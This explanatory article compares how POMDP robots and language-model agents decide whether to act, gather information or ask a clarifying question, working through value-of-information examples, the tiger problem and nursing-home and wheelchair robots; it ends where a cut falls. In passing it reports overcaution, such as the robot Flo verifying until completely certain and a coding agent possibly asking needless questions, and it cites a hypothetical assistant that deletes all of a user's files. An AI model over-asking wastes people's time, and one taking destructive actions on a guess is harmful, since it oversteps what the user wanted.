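# When to ask and when to act: information-gathering in POMDP robots and clarifying questions by language-model agents

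## Acting, sensing and asking under uncertainty

A machine that carries out people's instructions rarely knows everything it needs to. It may be unsure where it is, what is behind a door, or what the person meant. It can act on its best guess, look for more evidence itself, or ask someone. Roboticists have studied this choice since the 1990s, largely using a mathematical model called the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Language-model agents, which now write software, book travel and manage files, constantly face the same choice because their users seldom say everything they want.

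Suppose someone hands a delivery robot a parcel and tells it to go to the meeting room, but the office building has two. The robot can set off for the busier room, drive past both to see where people are gathering, or ask which one the person means. A wrong guess wastes a trip, the detour uses time and battery, and the question takes a few seconds of somebody's attention.

Now suppose a user tells a software agent to delete the old version of a report, and the folder holds two files that fit. The agent can delete the more likely one, open both and compare them, or ask the user. Both instructions are underspecified, meaning they lack something the agent needs to choose the right action. A clarifying question asks the user for the missing information.

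OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives a cruder example, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should identify which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details on their own while keeping control of real-world side effects. Neither guideline specifies when a question is worth asking. By the 1960s, decision theorists had a way to calculate this, starting from a representation of what the agent does not know.

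### Belief, observations and the POMDP

The state is the set of facts that matter to the agent's choice, such as the robot's position or the room the person has in mind. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give the example of a robot in a large building that might be almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance of the fifth. They explain that an agent must consider how uncertain it is, as well as which state is most probable, because a lost robot may do best to ask for directions, read a map or search for a landmark.

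An agent updates its belief using an observation model, which gives the probability of each reading or answer, given the true state and the action the agent has just taken. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates this with a sensor that is right 80% of the time about which of two states is the true one. Under Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of the reading in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 1. An agent that starts at 50–50 moves to 80–20 after one reading from this sensor. A second reading that agrees with the first moves it to about 94–6, if the sensor's errors are independent.

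A robot's belief about where it is also changes when it moves and when it fails to see its goal. Kaelbling and her coauthors give the example of a robot in a row of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way. The robot starts out equally likely to be in squares one, two and four. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities of those squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square rises to 0.74.

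A POMDP puts these pieces together. It consists of:

- the possible states, actions and observations;
- a transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- the observation model;
- a reward for each action in each state, negative where the action costs something.

The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. It does not need to store its whole history, because a correctly computed belief contains everything in past actions and readings that bears on the present state. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, therefore only has to map beliefs to actions.

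For the robot with the parcel, the intended room is part of the hidden state. "Where should I take this?" is an action, and the reply is an observation that speech recognition may garble. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because nearly every action does both. Stopping to ask delays the robot, and crashing in a dead end reveals where it is. An information-gathering action is therefore one that the agent takes mainly for what it reveals, and it has drawbacks like any other action. The drawbacks are obvious in some of the oldest applications, which Spaan mentions, where someone has to stop a machine or close a bridge to inspect it.

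### How a language-model agent finds things out

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task through repeated tool calls and messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses much the same definition, and its examples of tool use include running code and calling outside services. Most of these calls gather information. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for a widely used coding agent, gives the example of a user telling the agent to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Five of these six steps gather information, and only the edit is meant to change the project.

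Claude Code treats asking the user as another tool call. According to Anthropic, the model uses the AskUserQuestion tool to ask multiple-choice questions when it needs a decision or a clarification. This resembles a POMDP in that questions are among the available actions, alongside searches and edits. However, the loop does not require an explicit belief state or a penalty for taking the user's time. The model chooses each action based on what it has read so far.

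Anthropic used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of them it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, in 21% to gather diagnostic information or test results, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of some awareness of uncertainty, but warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Checking this requires knowing how valuable each answer was as well as how many questions the agent asked.

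### The value of information

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Ronald Howard (1966) developed the measure that fits here, the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents, and their notation is easy to follow. Let b be the agent's belief, θ the hidden fact (what the user means), and U(θ, a) the utility of action a if θ is true. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best available action:

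V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

To value a question q, go through its possible answers y. For each one, update the belief, find the best action under the new belief, and note its expected utility. Average these figures, weighting each by the probability of the answer, and subtract what the agent could have had without asking:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q, b) V(b after y) − V(b)

The agent asks a question when the expected gain in utility from the answer outweighs the person's time, the interruption and the delay. Getting a language model to supply the probabilities and utilities is a separate and harder problem.

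In the example of the two report files, the conversation so far leads the agent to assign probability 0.8 to the user wanting the March draft deleted and 0.2 to the May draft. Deleting the right file has a utility of 10. If the system keeps backups, deleting the wrong one has a utility of −10, because somebody has to notice the mistake and restore the file. Deleting the March draft at once then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. A truthful answer from the user would guarantee a utility of 10, so the answer adds 4.

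Without backups, a wrong deletion costs 100. Deleting the March draft now comes to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and deleting the May draft to −78. If the agent must delete one of them, the best it can do unaided is −12, and the answer adds 22. Let a question cost 5:

| | With backups | Without backups |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the likelier file | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of a wrong deletion | 10 | 100 |
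| Value of acting now | 6 | −12 |
| Value after a perfect answer | 10 | 10 |
| Value of information | 4 | 22 |
| Best choice if a question costs 5 | act | ask |

The belief is the same in both columns, but the right decision differs. The decision also depends on whether the agent must delete a file. If it may leave both files alone, at a value of 0, then without backups V(b) rises from −12 to 0 and the answer adds 10 instead of 22. If the penalty for asking is 5, the agent should still ask. If the penalty is 15, it should ask only if it must delete a file.

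Free information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of notes on Bayesian decision theory, has a stronger theorem that waiting for free evidence is strictly better than deciding now if the evidence might change the decision. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the corresponding point about assistants. An answer has no value as information if it changes neither the agent's belief, nor what the agent is permitted to do, nor the value of its later actions.

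An answer can shift the agent's belief substantially and still be worthless. Suppose the user is away and the agent can only ask a colleague, who picks the right file 80% of the time. The agent's belief in March rises to 0.94 if the colleague says March and falls to 0.5 if the colleague says May. At 0.5, deleting the May draft is no better than deleting the March one. Neither reply gives the agent a reason to switch, so the question's value is exactly 0, with or without backups.

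### Information gain

Information gain, a measure that goes back to Dennis Lindley (1956), is the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, which is measured in bits and is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the truth. A belief of 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. The colleague's reply removes 0.18 bits on average, so it has some information gain even though it is worth nothing. The user's reply removes all 0.72 bits whether or not there are backups, although it is worth 4 with them and 22 without.

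Information gain has the practical advantage that nobody has to assign numerical values to outcomes. Where all mistakes are about equally bad, it may be a reasonable substitute for value of information. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares the two measures by building two versions of an assistant, one that seeks valuable answers and one that seeks informative ones. Both versions apply a penalty to messages that exceed a word budget, and the penalty rises steadily from 0 at the budget to 1 at twice the budget.

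### Why a fixed confidence threshold falls short

Some systems use neither measure and ask whenever the model's confidence in its best action drops below a set threshold. In the report files example, confidence is 0.8 with or without backups, so no threshold gives the right choice in both cases. A threshold of 0.75 makes the agent act both times, which is under-asking when there are no backups, because acting is worth −12 and asking is worth 10 − 5 = 5. A threshold of 0.9 makes it ask both times. This is over-asking when there are backups, since acting is worth 6 and asking is worth 5, but the error is milder here.

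The threshold leaves out the stakes and the penalty for asking. Let p be the probability of the likelier of two readings, R the reward for the right action, L the loss from the wrong one and c the penalty for asking a question. When the agent must act, a perfect answer is worth (1 − p)(R + L), so the agent should ask when p is below 1 − c/(R + L). That cutoff is 0.75 with backups and about 0.95 without. If the penalty rises to 10 and there are backups, the cutoff drops to 0.5, and asking has no net benefit even when both readings are equally likely.

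Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft Outlook that estimated from an email's text how likely the reader was to want an appointment, and used that estimate to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or draft one. If the only options are acting and doing nothing, the program should act when the probability that the user wants the action exceeds a cutoff, which is the harm of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a wanted one. If harm and benefit are equal, the cutoff is 0.5. If the user is deep in other work and an unwanted interruption does four times as much harm as a wanted action does good, the cutoff is 0.8. Adding the option to ask produces two cutoffs, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

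Horvitz's LookOut let users set its two thresholds by hand, and he pointed out that any such threshold implies a set of utilities. A fixed threshold therefore seems best understood as a rule that is right for one set of stakes but goes wrong if they change and it isn't adjusted. Dong and colleagues object to fixed thresholds on similar grounds, since someone has to retune them for each task and each penalty for asking.

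One weakness of computing the value of information is that it depends on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If the agent says 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time, then with backups the user's answer is really worth 8. An agent that declined to ask because of the penalty of 5 therefore made a mistake that it could not detect from its own calculation.

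The formula also calculates the value of each question as if it were the last one before acting. This is called one-step lookahead, and Dong et al. use it too. In the example without backups, say the agent can consult a second colleague who, like the first, is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each consultation subtracts 5 from the reward. Under one-step lookahead, the first consultation has a value of 0, so the agent deletes the March draft, with an expected reward of −12. But it could ask the first colleague, consult the second only if the first says May, and follow the second's answer. The expected reward would then be about −8, including the consultations. Gathering information more than once before acting also helps in the tiger problem, a standard POMDP exercise. A POMDP planner can find such sequences because it values an action by everything that may follow from it,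 though Spaan notes that exact solutions are typically feasible only for small problems.

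## Paying to sense: the tiger problem and robot localization

In the tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain how POMDP policies behave, an agent can give up a little reward to gain information. It faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent receives 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door, so what the agent heard earlier no longer helps.

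### When the agent has heard enough

Let p be the agent's belief that a particular door is safe. Opening that door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100, which is −45 when the agent has no idea where the tiger is (p = 0.5).

Suppose the agent has only one step left. Information is useless to it because it has no later decision to make, but it can still listen to limit its loss to 1. Opening the door is better only if the expected reward, 110p − 100, is more than −1, so p must be above 99/110, or 0.90.

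One hearing moves the belief from 0.5 to 0.85, which is too low to justify opening a door. The 15% chance of meeting the tiger lowers the expected reward by 15, while the 85% chance of the reward adds only 8.5. If a second hearing agrees with the first, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the door is 6.7. If the second hearing disagrees, the belief returns to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on the lead, meaning how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

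| Lead | Belief (85% accuracy) | Value of opening | Belief (65% accuracy) | Value of opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.65 | −28.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 0.775 | −14.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 0.865 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.922 | 1.5 |
| 5 | above 0.999 | 10.0 | 0.957 | 5.2 |

When the game goes on indefinitely and listening is 85% accurate, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, and then open the other door. The agent can follow this policy with a small counter instead of calculating probabilities as it plays.

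The policy is different when few steps remain. With two steps left, the agent should listen first, however sure it is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would be reshuffled and the agent would use its last step to listen, for a reward of −1. If it listens first, it receives the same −1 but opens the door with better evidence. It should also listen first with three steps left, but with four or more, the optimal policy sometimes opens a door immediately.

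In the repeated game, the agent should stop at a lead of two, even though a third hearing in its favor would cut the risk from 3% to about 0.5%. Reaching a lead of two takes 2.7 hearings on average, so each round earns 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0. Reaching a lead of three takes 4.2 hearings and earns 5.2, so an agent that faced the doors only once should wait for three. But when the game repeats, each extra hearing delays the next reward as well as subtracting 1, and the agent earns 1.08 per step if it stops at two and 0.98 if it stops at three.

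The best strategy also depends on the penalty for meeting the tiger. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, an earlier paper on the same problem, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman found that as the penalty shrinks, the best strategy is to listen once before choosing, and eventually not to listen at all. As a rough guide, in the last-step calculation a belief of 0.85 is enough to open a door once the penalty is below about 63, and a blind guess beats listening once it is below 12.

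### Why a lead of four is not enough at 65% accuracy

Kaelbling and colleagues also solve a version in which listening is right only 65% of the time. The agent must then hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before it opens a door. Waiting for a lead of five looks too cautious, because a lead of four already gives a belief of 0.92, above 0.90.

The 0.90 threshold applies only to the last step, where the alternative to opening is to lose 1 and stop. Earlier in the game, the agent can lose 1 and perhaps open the door later with better odds. Opening is worth 1.5 at a lead of four and 5.2 at a lead of five. Another reason to wait is that opening discards the agent's evidence, since the tiger moves and the agent's belief returns to 0.5. With such poor hearing, the agent needs about 15 more hearings on average to build another lead of five.

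Both effects show up in the long-run values. A discount factor of 0.75, which reduces a reward's value by a quarter for each step of delay, reproduces the published policies at both accuracies. With this discount factor, listening again has a higher long-run value than opening at a lead of four (−0.4 versus −1.2), but opening has the higher value at a lead of five (2.6 versus 1.1). A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95, should wait for a lead of six. A confidence threshold taken from the last step is therefore wrong for the rest of the game, by an amount that depends on the sensor's accuracy and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

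### Two ways to undervalue listening

Planners often simplify these calculations, and two common shortcuts make listening look worthless. The first is one-step lookahead. Suppose the agent plays a single round, hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and can walk away for a reward of 0. At the start, opening a door has an expected reward of −45, so the agent would walk away. After one hearing, opening the better door still has an expected reward of −6.5, so it would walk away whichever side the sound came from. Because one hearing can't change the decision, its value of information is 0, and listening reduces the reward by 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore leaves at once.

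If the agent plans two hearings, they agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. When they agree, it opens a door for an expected reward of 6.68, and when they disagree, it walks away. The plan is worth 0.745 × 6.68 − 2, or about 2.98. If the agent keeps listening after a disagreement, it can get the 4.0 or 5.2 worked out above. The first hearing has value only because it lets the second one settle whether to open a door. At 65% accuracy, leaving immediately is the best choice, so one-step lookahead can reach the right decision even though it ignores the value of later hearings.

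The other shortcut is QMDP, usually traced to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), though Cassandra and colleagues had already described the rule. The planner works out how good each action would be in each state if the agent could always see the state. It then averages those values, weighted by the current belief, and picks the action with the highest average. This assumes that the agent will be uncertain for one more step and will know the state after that.

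In the repeated tiger problem, an agent that knew where the tiger was would collect 10 on every step. QMDP assumes the agent will know this from the next step on, whatever it does now, so the future reward is the same for every action and cancels out of the comparison. That leaves only the expected immediate rewards, 110p − 100 for opening a door and −1 for listening, so QMDP opens a door when p is above 0.90. At 85% accuracy this happens to be the optimal policy, but at 65% QMDP opens at a lead of four, which is too early.

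A QMDP agent listens in this game only because listening has the smallest immediate penalty. Suppose it can also wait, with an immediate reward of 0. That beats −1 for listening and −45 for opening a door, so the agent waits. Waiting teaches it nothing, so its belief stays at 0.5 and it keeps waiting forever, always expecting to learn where the tiger is without listening. Cassandra and colleagues point out that policies of this kind never act to gain information, and are therefore suboptimal in many environments.

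### Moving to find out where one is

A robot in an office building can face a similar problem. It may have an accurate map and still not know where on the map it is, because one stretch of corridor looks much like another. Most localization methods of the 1990s were passive, meaning they interpreted sensor readings but did not control where the robot went. Burgard, Fox and Thrun (1997), in *Active Mobile Robot Localization*, proposed letting the robot choose its movements to locate itself, and they expanded on the method the following year.

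The robot in Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1998), in *Active Markov Localization for Mobile Robots*, keeps a belief over its position and heading, on a grid with cells 10 to 15 cm wide and angles 1 or 2 degrees apart. At the start every position is equally likely. The robot then gives each possible action a a score:

score(a) = H(b) − E[H(b after a)] − β C(a)

H(b) is the entropy of the current belief, and the second term is the expected entropy after the robot moves and reads its sensors, averaged over the possible readings. C(a) is the cost of the movement, and β, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight given to that cost relative to the reduction in entropy. The formula has the same form as the value of information, with the reduction in entropy in place of the gain in utility.

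Fox and colleagues' choice of actions matters as much as the score. If the robot compared only single motor commands, such as moving forward one meter, it could stay in the corridor indefinitely, because one more meter of corridor gives it almost no information, like the single hearing that can't change a decision. They therefore treat a whole trip to a target point as one action and define the target relative to the robot, for example nine meters back and four to the left. That point may be open floor if the robot is in one place and a wall if it is in another. The robot averages over its belief to estimate how likely each point is to be blocked, and then finds the lowest-cost path.

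In one run, the robot wandered for about ten meters and narrowed its belief to six likely positions. Entering any of the offices would have given it a lot of information, since their furniture differed, but the end of the corridor offered a better trade-off between information and travel. Going there left two likely positions. Nothing else in the corridor could distinguish them, so the robot entered one of the two rooms that took the least travel to reach, recognized it from the furniture, and drove straight to its destination.

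The method succeeded in all of its more than 20 runs, while random wandering and wall-following failed in all 10 of theirs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the wandering routines couldn't get the robot through narrow doors, and in this building the robot had to enter a room to resolve the ambiguity. The runs show that the method can get a robot to the informative places, but they don't show how it would compare with a random explorer that could also reach them.

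A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison. The robot drove up and down a symmetrical corridor with all the doors closed, and could read only one sensor at a time. The researchers had put a single box on one side, which only the robot's ultrasound sensors could detect. They compared choosing the sensor by expected entropy with choosing it at random:

- With ultrasound alone, the robot located itself significantly faster when it chose its sensors.
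- With the laser alone, choosing made no difference, because no laser reading could tell one end of the corridor from the other.
- With both, the robot that chose was certain of its position in under 400 seconds, while the random one never became certain during the experiment.

The robot that chose between sensors used ultrasound mainly at the box's location and the matching spot on the opposite side, where only ultrasound could detect whether the box was there. For everything else, it mostly relied on the laser, which was more accurate on average.

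Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still greedy, since it judges each trip without planning the next. They never saw this stop the robot from locating itself, but they note that it can, and that finding the best exploration plan is computationally intractable in general. Another approach is to avoid getting lost. *Coastal Navigation* (Roy, Burgard and colleagues, 1998) plans robot paths by analogy with ships that stay near the coast, where sailors can tell their position.

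### Rewarding certainty and rewarding better decisions

Active localization rewards the robot for being certain. An exact POMDP planner has no such reward, and gathers information only if this leads to better results later. The two approaches often agree because, as Kaelbling and colleagues explain, an agent with a high-entropy belief can't choose its actions well and so tends to receive less reward, while an agent near certainty can pick the action that suits the true state.

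Information gain and value to the decision rank the two hearings differently in the single round of the tiger game with the option to leave. The first hearing removes 0.39 bits of uncertainty on average, nearly twice the 0.21 bits the second removes. But the first can't change the decision by itself. Once the agent has had it, a second hearing raises the agent's expected reward from 0 to about 5, before subtracting the 1-point penalty for listening.

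Sometimes the goal of a task is certainty, as when a security system has to work out who is in a building. Standard POMDPs handle this awkwardly because they attach rewards to states and actions, so the expected reward is a weighted average over the belief, and entropy can't be written as that kind of average. Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues (2010) extended the POMDP to let the reward depend directly on the belief. They showed that if the reward function is convex, meaning it curves upward toward certainty as negative entropy does, the long-run value function is convex too. Planners can then approximate the value function with linear pieces and use modified versions of existing algorithms.

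Matthijs Spaan, Tiago Veiga and Pedro Lima (2015) kept the standard model and gave the agent extra actions that state a conclusion, such as "the person is in room 3". A correct statement earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and the agent can decline to make one. If the reward is 1 and the penalty 9, a statement has a positive expected reward only when its probability of being correct is above 0.9. The designer can therefore choose how certain the agent should aim to be, and the agent gets no reward for becoming more certain about anything it cannot make a statement about. This design seems safer when only some of the uncertainty matters, but somebody must still decide in advance which parts matter.

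Weighted entropy is another way to make that decision. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) uses it for a search-and-rescue robot that reports to a human operator. The operator wants to hear about every victim but not about every pile of rubble. The formula multiplies each possibility's contribution to the entropy by a weight. If A, B and C are possible and all the weight is on A, learning whether B or C is true has no value once A is ruled out. The robot learns the weights from the scores the operator gives its reports.

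Entropy can also help a planner that tries to maximize ordinary rewards but doesn't have time to find the best plan. POMCP, a widely used planner, simulates many possible futures from the current belief and spends most of its simulations on the actions that have done best so far. In *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, Pokharel (2024) argues that this disadvantages information-gathering when the reward comes much later. An early clue looks valuable only in simulations where the agent gets the clue, makes many correct moves and then uses it, and the planner seldom tries that sequence.

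Pokharel tested this on a map with two identical hallways. Each hallway has a prize worth 100 and a trap worth −100 at its far end, with their positions swapped between the two hallways. Any action that reaches neither has a reward of −1. A short side passage reveals which hallway the agent is in. The modified planner, POMCPe, adds a bonus to each action when choosing what to simulate. The bonus is proportional to the largest drop in entropy in any simulated future that follows the action, and it shrinks as the planner tries the action more often. In principle, entropy therefore guides the search without changing the agent's goal.

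In 100 runs on a small map, plain POMCP never entered the side passage and averaged a total reward of 4.85. POMCPe almost always entered it and averaged 82.35 out of a possible 88. Even when the agent started one move away from the clue, POMCP averaged −36, while POMCPe averaged 89.93.

On a larger map, POMCPe reached the prize in 95% of runs and POMCP in 62%, but POMCPe took so long that its discounted reward was slightly below zero, compared with 5.5 for POMCP. If the other 5% of its runs ended in the trap, POMCPe made about 37 ordinary moves per run, while the best route needs 14. Pokharel suggests that the planner may choose a roundabout path because the bonus is the same however late the clue arrives. The bonus may also be too large. It shrinks so slowly that, at the weight Pokharel used, working out which hallway the agent is in would still earn more than 100 points after 10,000 simulations,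 which is more than the prize itself.

Rewarding information can also go wrong when the robot doesn't know a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) simulated a person and a robot taking turns as they cook together. The person has one of 30 recipes in mind, many of which begin the same way, and the robot has to work out which one from what the person does. The researchers' planner favors actions that would be useful for many recipes, such as fetching a spoon, and that lead to a point where the person's next move will reveal the recipe. They compared it with several other planners, including one that tries to maximize information gain while also rewarding actions that fit the most likely recipe.

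A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The pair needed 0.70 extra steps with the researchers' planner and 7.02 with the information-gain planner. Ghose and colleagues offer over-exploration as one possible explanation, since the information-gain planner favors actions that would shift its current belief most and so may keep investigating possibilities that won't reveal what the person wants. They did not measure this separately, and some of their examples point to a different fault. In a demonstration with a real robot, a researcher playing the cook was making a kale and tomato smoothie, and the information-gain planner fetched an onion. It seems to have committed too early to an action that helps with only a few recipes, rather than explored for too long.

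The researchers also tested their planner with only one of its two preferences at a time. Without the preference for generally useful actions, it was poor at identifying the recipe. When it had no preference for informative actions, it avoided the specific steps that the meal required and wasted more turns. The full planner did better than both of these versions on every measure. Every information-gathering action here used up a turn, so the robot did best when that action was likely to be useful whatever it revealed.

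## A robotic wheelchair that asks where to go

The cooking robot had to infer the person's recipe from their actions. A robot that can talk can ask people what they want, but it may mishear the answer. *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning* (Roy, Pineau and Thrun, 2000) models this problem as a POMDP in which the hidden state is what the user wants and the observations are noisy speech.

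### A nursing-home robot with poor hearing

The robot, Florence Nightingale (Flo for short), was a prototype nursing home assistant. It could tell the time, go through a medication schedule, list the programs on three TV channels, and drive to the kitchen or the bedroom. Its microphone was on the robot, some distance from the person speaking, and picked up background noise.

The model had 13 states and 20 actions, ten that carried out requests and ten that asked for clarification or confirmation. The observations were 16 keywords from a speech recognizer, plus one for nonsense. The reward for satisfying a request was 100. The penalty was about 1 for asking a question and 100 for most wrong responses. It was larger for driving off by mistake, because that does more harm than reading out the wrong TV listing.

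In one exchange, a user wanted the robot to go to the bedroom, but the recognizer returned "that that hello be". This left the robot's belief with an entropy of 1.84 bits, so it asked the user to confirm the place. For the next utterance the recognizer returned "the bedroom any i", which cut the entropy to 0.19 bits, and the robot drove to the bedroom.

The exact methods of the time could not find the best policy for all 13 states, so Roy and his coauthors summarized each belief by its most likely state and its entropy, and planned over those summaries. They reasoned that a household robot's confusions tend to be local. It may mistake ABC for NBC, but is unlikely to mistake a TV request for a coffee request. On a smaller problem with seven states, the exact solution earned the most reward but took 729 seconds to compute, compared with 0.7 seconds for the approximation.

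They compared this manager with a conventional one based on a Markov decision process (MDP), which treats the user's request as known. Over 100 simulated dialogues, the POMDP manager averaged a reward of 231 per dialogue and the MDP manager 50. The POMDP manager was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 77 compared with 194. The simulation drew its speech errors from the same model that the planners had used, so the POMDP manager had the exact error probabilities, while a real robot would have only estimates.

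The researchers then had three people try both managers without knowing which was which:

| User | Speech recognition | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Extra time per request with the POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | best | 0.18 | 0.36 | 15% |
| 1 | between | 0.10 | 0.55 | −5% |
| 2 | worst | 0.10 | 0.83 | 34% |

As recognition got worse, the MDP manager made more mistakes, while the POMDP manager spent more time on questions and kept its error rate low. This happened without anyone changing a setting, because garbled speech leaves the belief spread over several requests for longer, and the policy calls for another question when the belief is spread out. Roy and colleagues call the user test preliminary, and its results are only suggestive because it had three participants and the error counts varied widely.

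The penalty for asking a question also affects how well such a robot performs. In *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes*, Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues (2003) tested this on Flo's successor, Pearl, using two POMDPs that differed only in their penalties. One penalized every action equally, and the other penalized a question less than a wrong movement. The second made significantly fewer errors, especially with the two users whose speech the recognizer recognized least accurately.

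Setting these rewards by hand is difficult. Roy and his coauthors found Flo overly cautious because it kept verifying until it was completely certain. They suggested penalizing each further question in a conversation more heavily, or learning the rewards from how satisfied users were.

### Learning how much a user minds questions

Finale Doshi and Nicholas Roy took up the second suggestion at MIT. The wheelchair in their paper *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement* has to find out where its user wants to go and then give the navigation software a destination. The speech recognizer may return "coffee machine" when the user says "copy machine". Even with perfect speech recognition, "my desk" and "my office" may refer to the same place, and "the elevator" may refer to any of several.

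The POMDP in their user study had:

- 10 states, for what the user might want, such as a trip to the printer;
- 38 observations, which were keywords from the speech recognizer;
- 21 actions, including open questions ("How can I help you?"), confirmations ("Do you want to go to the coffee machine area?") and driving to a place.

At first, the wheelchair strongly associated one keyword with each state, for example "printer" with the printer, and had no information about what the other keywords referred to. The designers also did not know how much a given user would mind being taken to the wrong place or asked too many questions.

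One way to handle this is to start from a guess and correct it with experience. *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management* (Doshi and Roy, 2007) explains how a manager that plans with its average guess can get stuck. Suppose a user prefers open questions to confirmations, but the designers have guessed the opposite. The manager always confirms because that seems to carry a smaller penalty, so it never asks an open question or discovers the error. In the paper's simulation, a manager with bad initial guesses had a median reward of only 26.5 after 120 trials, compared with 85 for one with good initial guesses.

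To fix this, they made the user's preferences part of the hidden state. The wheelchair then has a belief about both the destination and the kind of person it is carrying, and can plan to learn about either. With this change, the simulated manager reached the same performance whatever its initial belief. It did best during the learning period when it initially assumed the user was hard on mistakes, because the extra questions this caused carried only a small penalty.

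However, the wheelchair still needs evidence about preferences, which the user's words don't provide. Saying "printer" helps identify the destination but doesn't show how annoying the last question was. In the first version, users had to score every action. Doshi and Roy found this tedious, and it was hard to explain to people which scores would produce the behavior they wanted. The wheelchair also had to make a bad mistake before it could learn how bad the mistake was.

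### Asking what to do

Doshi and Roy's alternative is the meta-query, a question about what the wheelchair should do. If the wheelchair's confidence in the destination is fairly high, it says "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer" and asks whether it should go. If its confidence is lower, it says "may want" instead of "definitely want". A cautious user might answer yes to the first version and no to the second. If the user says no, the wheelchair proposes other actions, such as confirming the destination first, until the user agrees to one.

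The wheelchair can confirm a destination by asking, for example, whether the user wants to go to the printer, or it can use a meta-query to ask whether it has enough information to set off. From the answer to a meta-query, it can therefore learn about the user's tolerance for risk without driving anyone to the wrong place.

Their earlier meta-queries were hypothetical. The wheelchair could ask whether it should still confirm the destination when it was 90% certain, whether it should try confirming a place when it was only 40% certain, and whether it should list options when it had no idea. They tested these queries in a simulation with four kinds of user. The penalty was 5 for asking an open question, 1 for confirming the right place, either 5 or 10 for asking the user to confirm a wrong place, and either 100 or 500 for driving to a wrong place. Arriving at the right place gave a reward of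 100.

These numbers determine which questions are informative. When the wheelchair is 90% certain, driving at once has an expected penalty of 10 or 50, depending on the user. Confirming first has an expected penalty of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, or 1.9 for a user who dislikes wrong guesses more. All four kinds of user should therefore want a confirmation, so the answer reveals little about which kind the user is.

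When the wheelchair's best guess has a 40% chance of being right, confirming it has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4 for one kind of user and 6.4 for the other, while an open question has a penalty of 5. Counting only these immediate penalties, the wheelchair should confirm its guess with the first kind of user and ask the second an open question. This fits Doshi and Roy's finding that the penalty for a wrong confirmation influenced the policy much more than the penalty for a wrong trip, even though a wrong trip is far worse.

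In these simulations, meta-queries barely changed the median reward but greatly reduced the number of very bad conversations with a demanding user. The benefit was smaller with a forgiving user, and came from learning that some caution was unnecessary.

Real conversations were less orderly. One volunteer agreed that the wheelchair should list options when it didn't know the destination. It offered Seth's office, then Nick's office, to which the volunteer replied, "No, I mean yes." The wheelchair could not interpret this, so it suggested three more places before offering Nick's office again. Another user declined the list, so the wheelchair asked open questions instead.

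### Why 48 user models were too many

Doshi and Roy could solve the whole problem at once with a standard approximate POMDP solver when they used only four user models, but not when they used 48.

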